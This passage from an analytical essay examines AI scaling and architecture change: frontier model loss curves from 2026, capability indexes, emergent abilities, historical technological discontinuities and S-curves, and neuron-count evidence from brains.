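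Software is another barrier to new architectures. When many requests begin with the same text, a server running a transformer can store the keys and values for that text and reuse them up to any token. A recurrent layer overwrites its memory as it reads, so earlier versions are lost unless the software saves copies. LMSYS had to rebuild this kind of reuse, along with memory management and scheduling, before its software could run Kimi K3. A small laboratory with a promising design rarely gets that much help. Anil argues that an architecture with better theoretical properties has no practical value if it runs badly on existing hardware.

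The largest companies can afford the experiments and engineering that a new architecture requires. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. Companies have little reason to publish what they find, so a better design could be in use for some time before outsiders know about it.

Hybrids lower these barriers because developers can replace only some of the layers, keep the feed-forward networks, the data and most of the training code, and go back if the results disappoint. Hybrids also make it harder to settle whether transformers can keep scaling. Three quarters of the layers in Kimi K3 don't use standard attention, but the model still relies on attention for exact recall. People who think the transformer has limits can say that developers have already replaced most of it, while people who trust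 in scaling can say that it has absorbed another useful component, as it absorbed mixtures of experts. If developers keep replacing the transformer one layer at a time, and each step brings a gain of a factor of two or less, it could disappear without any sudden jump in performance.

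## What successive frontier models show

Nearly all the controlled comparisons of architectures use models far smaller than the ones people rely on. For the largest models, the only evidence is how each new release performed. That evidence improved at the end of 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models.

### Thirteen OpenAI models

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, although he recognized that this would show competitors where the company stood. All are base models, which have been pretrained but have had no reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested each on the same sample of its private code, which it had kept out of the training data.

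METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Cotra and Denain found that the second line, from February 2026 on, is seven times as steep as the first, at 0.156 a year. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

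The shallow line describes the early years poorly. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, the loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5. So nearly all the fall between 2022 and 2025 happened in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That step took a year, by the release dates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The loss fell by 0.08 in that year, and in 2026 it is falling only twice as fast.

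If the loss had kept falling by 0.08 a year after GPT-4, it would have reached roughly 0.61 by November 2026. The model that began producing OpenAI's major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76. Linear extrapolation sets a demanding standard, since scaling laws predict progressively smaller falls, and one pair of models is weak evidence for any rate. Still, 2026 looks more like a recovery from a long stall than a sevenfold acceleration of steady progress.

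### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no breakthrough. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all those improvements together and use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2, enough time for another large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

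Steady growth in compute can't explain the bend. Under a scaling law, the distance to the loss floor shrinks by a fixed percentage with every doubling of compute. For it to shrink seven times as fast with the same exponent, compute has to double seven times as often. A company that had been tripling its effective compute every year (counting better methods as extra compute) would have to start multiplying it by about 2,200 every year. A much smaller increase would be enough if the company had stalled and then released a backlog.

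Better data may also have contributed. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. OpenAI's test sample is code, so more code in training would lower the loss on it, perhaps without improving predictions of other text as much.

AI systems may have sped up the research itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's November assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was already accelerating AI research far more than he had expected. Such a speedup could plausibly have caused the later part of OpenAI's fall. It explains the bend less well, because much of the research behind a model from March 2026 must date from 2024 and 2025, when AI could help less.

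The bend could be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artefact explains the shape, but mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a model's errors over a file add up to 910. If the file is split into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.91, but if it is split into 950 longer tokens, the loss is 0.96, even though the model predicts the file equally well. A switch to longer tokens in 2024 could therefore have hidden some progress during the flat years, but it couldn't by itself have produced a fall two years later.

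### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

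The companies used different test data, so these curves don't show which company has the lower loss, but their shapes are still informative. The curve bends less for the company that hadn't stalled, as one would expect if OpenAI was clearing a backlog. A discovery that reached both companies in early 2026 should have bent both curves sharply.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Much of what happens after pretraining doesn't show up in loss, as the equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 showed. The capability gap is wider between GPT-4o and o1's successor, o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives o3 roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

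A public measure shows nearly the same gap. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for pairs of OpenAI models that had similar losses, according to Lorica and Don't Worry About the Vase.

| Earlier model | Score | Later model with similar loss | Score |
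|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.6 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.7 |

The loss test can't detect reasoning because the model must predict the next token immediately, even if it would have found the answer after a page of working. OpenAI accordingly says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce its models' perplexity.

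The companies in this table keep their designs secret, so a hidden change of architecture could in principle account for some of the gains. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models, which makes this possibility easier to rule out. It made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without changing the architecture. V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and scores 133.1. R1 came out 25 days later and scores 139.7, and the two scores' 90% intervals do not overlap. By Epoch AI's estimates, the extra training raised total compute by only about 18%. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the score of a fixed architecture by roughly as much as the best models gained per year before reasoning models appeared.

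### Epoch's index before and after reasoning models

Epoch AI calculated those rates of ordinary progress by fitting one line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to those with it. The line for models without reasoning runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models runs from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and rises by 14 points a year. The reasoning line also starts higher. When o1-mini came out, it was at 137.3 and the other line was at about 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

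The estimated size and date of the change depend on the method. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which ran to December 2025, used two connected line segments and put the bend in April 2024, with progress rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% interval for the date ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reasoning models could still have caused the change, because the method didn't allow a vertical step, and connected lines fitted to data with a step tend to bend before it.

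Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the step more directly by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures and comparing how well they predicted the following six months. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, though several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools. Its data start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so they might not reveal a change.

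The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much. It also points out that developers began using written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so the timing cannot show which mattered most.

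One of those measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was about 9 minutes and o1's was 39, so most of that increase fell within the range where difficulty hardly rises. The later increase to 91 minutes with o3 was a smaller multiple but probably required a larger gain in ability.

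The acceleration also reached companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that a pseudonymous writer has kept since 2024, attributes the 2024 change to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores roughly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later, which would explain the second acceleration without any contribution from coding agents.

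Model size may also matter. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and saw a jump with the larger Mythos family, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump alone. A jump with a steeper slope fits the points well, but so do other explanations, because there are so few models.

### Why the index did not bend in 2026

Epoch's index shows no bend like the one in OpenAI's loss. The best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, about 15 points a year, which is close to the existing trend. Epoch's published fit uses data up to 1 September, so it excludes GPT-6.2. But METR reports no matching break in either Epoch's index or METR's own capability index.

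On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indexes let models write at length, so OpenAI's scores could have risen through better use of those tokens while its models' loss was flat, and through better pretraining afterwards.

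METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits the pairs of models in the table. But if lower loss helps at all, it also implies that gains from longer answers slowed just as pretraining recovered. That would be a strange coincidence unless OpenAI had moved people and computing power from work on longer answers to pretraining, which is quite possible.

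### What developers disclose about architecture

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes the model as transformer-style but withholds its size, training compute and data. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) says its models are mixture-of-experts transformers but doesn't give their dimensions. Anthropic has not published the architecture of its Claude models. The new loss curves add dates and losses, but OpenAI's curve leaves out training compute.

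The record doesn't rule out a new architecture as the cause of the fall of 2026, but nothing published about the bend requires one, and gw's account explains it without one.

Developers who publish their designs allow a better test. Moonshot AI's K2.6 scored 151.0 on Epoch's index in April 2026, and the company's next flagship, K3, which has a hybrid architecture, scored 157.3 87 days later. The gain was 6.3 points, compared with the 3.4 expected from the frontier trend. This apparent jump coincided with a change in architecture, but much else about the model changed at the same time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro improved almost as much, by 5.9 points between April and August, in an update that kept the model's name and presumably its architecture.

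### Abilities that appear suddenly

A larger model can suddenly do something that smaller ones couldn't, even with the same architecture. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' scores. For example, GPT-3's smaller versions could do almost no three-digit arithmetic, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

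One instructive case is a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the cause, because GPT-3 reads only from left to right and can't look ahead to later words. But PaLM, a Google model that also reads from left to right, beat chance after training with about eight times as much compute, so the obstacle was scale rather than architecture.

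*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of score creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of each token being right | Chance of a correct answer |
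|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in the left column appears in the right column as a long failure followed by a rapid rise. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden rise became gradual. With enough test questions, even small models did slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that the team examined on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

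This explains why extrapolation failed, but the change can still matter greatly in practice. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant measure for many purposes.

The choice of score doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same data. On some tasks, including a broad exam and school mathematics problems, the models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold was the same for different sizes, and it remained under smoother scores. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's losses, which come from different text. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that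 fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models reach the threshold. In some cases, a fine-tuned model showed an ability that, without fine-tuning, appeared only in a model trained with four times the compute.

A network can also acquire a new mechanism abruptly during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. If a story has already mentioned "Mr Dursley", such a head helps the model write "Dursley" after the next "Mr". These heads formed within a short period early in ordinary training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve. Transformers with only one layer never went through it, because their architecture did not allow the mechanism to form.

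Frontier developers, too, can predict a model's loss better than its abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. At the 2026 rate, a model's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

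### Predictions of a plateau

In late 2024, many observers thought that making models larger no longer brought worthwhile gains. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* cited employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic who said their next models were falling short of expectations. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* observed that for a year the leading companies had released surprisingly strong small models, but no larger models that were dramatically better than earlier ones.

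The losses of OpenAI's models show that these reports had a real basis, as the company's pretraining hardly improved for another year. Loss barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which is hard to reconcile with Raschka's reading of the same chart as proof that pretraining was never plateauing, merely boring. But it was a mistake to treat one company's difficulties as a limit of the method, because Anthropic's loss continued to fall, and OpenAI's did too once the company could scale up again.

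The forecasts were also wrong about the effects of a pause in pretraining. All three companies turned to fine-tuning and multi-step reasoning, and scores on Epoch's index then rose more than twice as fast as before. This was the largest acceleration in the record, and it would not have been visible from pretraining loss alone.

By 2026, models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Techkoll, OpenAI announced in December that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as a sphere also has the same smooth structure as a sphere.

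These results refute the prediction that large language models would stall near their 2024 level. They are weaker evidence about the transformer itself, because OpenAI hasn't said how much the models it used differ from the original 2017 design.

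## How often technologies have improved in jumps

The published losses of frontier models cover only four years, too short a period to show how often a change of method brings a sudden improvement. Other technologies have much longer records. The largest collection of these is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

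### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts takes the record before an advance, works out how fast it had been improving, and calculates how long the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain. It then subtracts the time that actually passed:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / old yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large". It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the advance clearly departed from an established trend. For exponential trends, the size of a discontinuity is calculated using logarithms. A technology that stalls for a century and then returns to its old trend in one leap has no discontinuity, so OpenAI's rapid fall in loss in 2026 doesn't count if it only made up for the earlier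 stall.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a clear example. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 kelvins in 1911 to 35 in 1986, and the accepted theory seemed to put the limit near 30. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* calculates an average rise of 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1987, researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvins. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvins would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is 140 years. Progress then continued at 5.7 kelvins a year, and at that rate the same gain would take about ten years. The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on how slow earlier progress was as well as on how large the advance is.

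### The ten clearest jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas. It found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large, but most came from sparse or noisy records. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | About 8,500 |
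| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
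| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these technologies had to cross a threshold before they could compete. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But no aircraft could set the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did in 1919, the record rose in a single step that reflected 16 years of gradual improvement in aircraft speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives the flight's speed as 106 knots, about four times that of the best liner. An AI architecture could produce a jump in the same way if it improved for years on narrow tasks before it could handle general ones.

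Many of the jumps were in one feature of a technology and did little for its overall value. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives per unit of energy. Across the whole sample, Grace counted 4.6 discontinuities per trend for product features such as size and 0.7 for all other measures. General intelligence is closer to overall performance than to a single feature, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to AI.

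Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that first versions are nearly always poor and leave many easy improvements to make. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The rate of progress can also change without a jump. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fiber and every two years after it, but it never got ten years ahead of trend.

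### A sample chosen for its jumps

AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in 32% of the trends it studied, but it had searched for trends likely to contain them. It collected about ninety suggestions, offered a bounty for more, and searched online images for graphs with abrupt rises. The group treats the 32% as a loose upper bound for technologies of this kind. The measured size of a discontinuity also depends on how researchers extrapolate the earlier trend. If ship size was following a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards a fixed date, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of trend.

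Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, took a less biased sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 12 of them big, and that another 13 might have had one. He guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a base rate of 8%. But the evidence for each technology is weaker, because he mostly read its Wikipedia article and used his own judgment.

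In a comment on the essay, Gwern objected that researchers with enough hindsight can find a measure that makes anything look continuous, even the Industrial Revolution. He thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. For example, large ships may have improved gradually from the perspective of European shipbuilders, but the Aztecs encountered them suddenly.

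Ten years of progress at once is also a very high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, it would mean a 33,000-fold gain in efficiency. Even by the higher estimates, the transformer's gain in 2017 was equal to about four years of progress. Another commenter on Sempere's essay calculated that if a secret project had cost a trillion dollars when the largest cost about $100 million, it would have put spending slightly less than four years ahead of its trend. AI could therefore make a very disruptive jump that AI Impacts would not class even as moderate.

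### Image recognition in 2012

In the ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, and an answer counts as correct if the right label is among five guesses. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 it fell to 16.4% with AlexNet, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that 9.4-point drop would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

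AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gets the same figure, as well as four years using the logarithm of the error and six using its reciprocal. These scales are arguably better because halving a small error is harder than trimming a large one. But the earlier trend consists of only two contests, too few to show what normal progress was. The comparison within 2012 is more convincing, because every other team still mislabeled at least a quarter of the images.

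AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates LeNet, an early convolutional network, to 1998. Such networks could read handwritten digits, but systems built on hand-designed image features did better on photographs until AlexNet in 2012. AlexNet trained for about a week on two consumer graphics cards, which made far more computation affordable, and it learned from over a million labeled images that had become available only in 2009. A larger budget therefore doesn't explain the improvement. By 2015, networks of the same general kind had brought the error down to 3.6%, below the 5.1% of a trained human annotator.

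### Machine translation from 2014

Before neural networks, the best translation systems combined stored phrases or grammatical patterns using statistics from translated texts. Researchers built the first competitive neural systems in 2014. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016) compares the approaches on the same English-to-German test, and Sennrich's later slides, *NMT*, add the result for 2017. The scores are in BLEU, where higher is better.

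| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 |

In 2015, the neural system scored three points below the best older system, and a year later it was well ahead. Whether that was a discontinuity depends on which older systems are used as the baseline. The best score among phrase-based and syntax-based systems had risen by 0.85 points a year since 2013, which puts the 2016 neural result about two years ahead of trend. Phrase-based systems alone had gained only 0.25 points a year, and against that trend the same result is about 15 years ahead. The two-year figure is fairer, because a user in 2015 could have chosen the syntax-based system.

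Neural translation was behind the older methods only briefly, and improvements to it help explain how it caught up. Sennrich's timeline for 2015 includes splitting rare words into pieces, which let the network handle words it had hardly seen, and new training methods that let it learn from untranslated text. More computation also helped, since neural systems needed graphics chips that the older methods did not. The same timeline lists the transformer in 2017 as one of several competitive architectures, so even specialists could not yet tell which design would dominate.

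### Go from 2015

Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts as saying that Go programs, adjusted for hardware, are a particularly important case to check. Go players measure strength differences in handicap stones, which are free moves given to the weaker side at the start. Programs had been improving by roughly one stone a year. In DeepMind's 2015 tests, AlphaGo gave four stones to Crazy Stone, one of the strongest existing programs, and still won 77% of the games. By this rough measure, AlphaGo was at least four years ahead. It beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In chess, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in program ratings between 1984 and 2018.

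Neural networks had played Go since the 1990s, but far less well than programs that searched through possible moves. By late 2014, a network that chose moves without search could beat GnuGo, an older search program, in 97% of games. AlphaGo then overtook the search programs, partly by combining such networks with search.

Spending explains some of the gain. A version of AlphaGo on one machine with eight graphics chips had a rating of about 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, and a version with 176 chips reached 3,140. More hardware during play added 250 points to a lead of 961. But this comparison leaves out the cost of training, and Crazy Stone did not use graphics chips. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee, using four specialized chips during play instead of 48. A commenter on Sempere's essay therefore goes too far in classing AlphaGo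 as a jump in investment and not in technology, although AlphaGo Zero's training also took an enormous amount of computation.

### Protein structure in 2018 and 2020

In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100 and roughly measure how much of the predicted protein is in the right place. For the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to copy from, the best group's median score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

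AI Impacts' formula is unreliable here because it divides by the earlier rate of progress, which was near zero, so it can give a discontinuity of almost any size. The 2020 result is more than ten years ahead of the average pace since 2006, but only about one year ahead of the pace from 2016 to 2018. CASP also uses different proteins each time, so part of any change may come from easier or harder targets. AlphaFold is still the strongest candidate among the four AI cases for a real break from trend.

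Older methods had included neural networks for decades. The networks had predicted local features of proteins since the late 1980s, and by 2016 leading groups were using them to predict which parts of a protein touch. DeepMind had more engineers and computing power than most university groups, but training AlphaFold 2 took only the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks. Between the two contests, the team replaced a convolutional network with one built around attention and trained it to produce the structure directly. The laboratory was the same and the public data had grown only modestly, so the new architecture probably accounts for much of the second gain.

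### S-curves

The S-curve model explains how design can change in steps while performance improves steadily. Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularized it in 1986. A new technology improves slowly at first while its developers learn what works, then quickly, and then slowly again as it approaches a limit. The usual formula is

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

P is performance at time t, L is the technology's limit, r sets how fast performance approaches that limit, and m is the date when performance reaches half of L. In this invented example, r is 0.5, and each technology has ten times the limit of the previous one and reaches its halfway point ten years later.

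| Year | First technology | Second | Third | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 50 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 92 | 76 | 92 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 99 | 500 | 500 |

From year 5 on, the best available performance grows tenfold every decade, even though each technology levels off. In year 5, the second technology is seven times worse than the first, so most buyers would reasonably ignore it. They switch soon after year 10, when the two are about equal, so the switch brings no jump. Real progress may look even smoother, because developers also make many small improvements in between. Korzekwa cites Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as a case where progress stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in the underlying technology.

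In the model, a jump requires the successor to be well ahead already when it first enters the record. Aircraft were ahead because they had lacked the range to compete earlier, and nuclear weapons were ahead because the Manhattan Project developed them in secret. Infrequent measurement can also produce an apparent jump. In the example, someone who checked only in years 10 and 15 would see performance rise more than fivefold and might not realize that the second technology had been catching up for years.

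The S-curve model is much weaker as a forecasting tool. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and the analyst also decides how many curves there are and where one technology ends and another begins. With that much freedom, a series of S-curves can match almost any rising record after the fact. If progress stops for good, the analyst can say that the technology had matured, and if it resumes, that a new curve had begun.

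Sood and Tellis, two marketing scholars, tested the model on 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance rose more like a staircase, with long flat periods followed by sharp gains. Rival technologies also overtook each other more than once. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, then regained it after almost 20 years. *The Myth of S-Curves*, in *Effective Executive*, says that most technologies show no S-shape and that several show more than one. In 2025, the stall in OpenAI's pretraining could easily have been mistaken for the top of an S-curve.

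## What brains suggest about size and structure

Both sides of the dispute over AI cite brains as evidence. People who favor scaling note that the human brain looks like an enlarged version of other primates' brains. People who expect new architectures answer that nervous systems have changed their basic organization several times, and that a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs.

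### Counting neurons

An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, so weight alone can't explain human intelligence. For a long time researchers had little besides weight to compare, because nobody had counted the neurons in whole brains. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent solved this in 2005 by turning brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples.

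Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compared rodents, insectivores and primates and found that their brains scale by different rules. Her 2013 chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* gives the figures. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier, because the neurons are also larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only ten or eleven times heavier. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human one, about 1.5 kilograms, would have 12 billion neurons. Human brains have about 86 billion, as the rule for primates predicts.

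The chapter's figures are 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee and 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans. On this view, much of the difference between a chimpanzee and a person could come from tripling the number of neurons in an existing design. The obstacle to this growth was energy. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs roughly 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. Herculano-Houzel suggests that apes could not eat enough raw food to support such a brain, and that cooking made it possible.

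Her theory has had one clear failure. In the 2013 chapter, she predicted that people have more neurons than any other animal, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion in an African elephant. Of these, 251 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain has about 6 billion, while the human cerebral cortex alone has about 16 billion. The theory still holds if only neurons in the cortex matter, but then their location matters as well as their number.

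The usual count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is also less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four men's brains, which allow an average from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later counted five women's brains and found an average of 67 billion. Lent still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The comparison with other primates is fairly safe with either average, because the women's brains were also lighter. The studies imply 57 billion neurons per kilogram for the men and 52 billion for the women, a small difference beside the sevenfold gap between primates and rodents.

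The figures for apes and extinct humans are weaker evidence because Herculano-Houzel calculated them from brain size using the primate rule, so they can't test whether the rule holds. A neuron count also doesn't show how the neurons connect, just as a parameter count doesn't show a network's architecture.

### One circuit across the cortex

The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles vision, movement and language in different regions, yet almost all of it has the same six layers of cells. Many neuroscientists have inferred that it repeats one small "canonical microcircuit" throughout. A transformer similarly repeats one block of operations, with different parameters in each layer. If the cortex works this way, enlarging it mostly adds copies of the same circuit, and human intelligence is an example of what scaling one architecture can achieve.

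Early counts supported this. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* recounts that researchers found 80 to 120 neurons in every cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide, across several regions and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with 270. Later studies found much more variation. Herculano-Houzel reports that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of surface differs at least threefold between primate species, and *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports systematic differences between regions of a single mouse's cortex.

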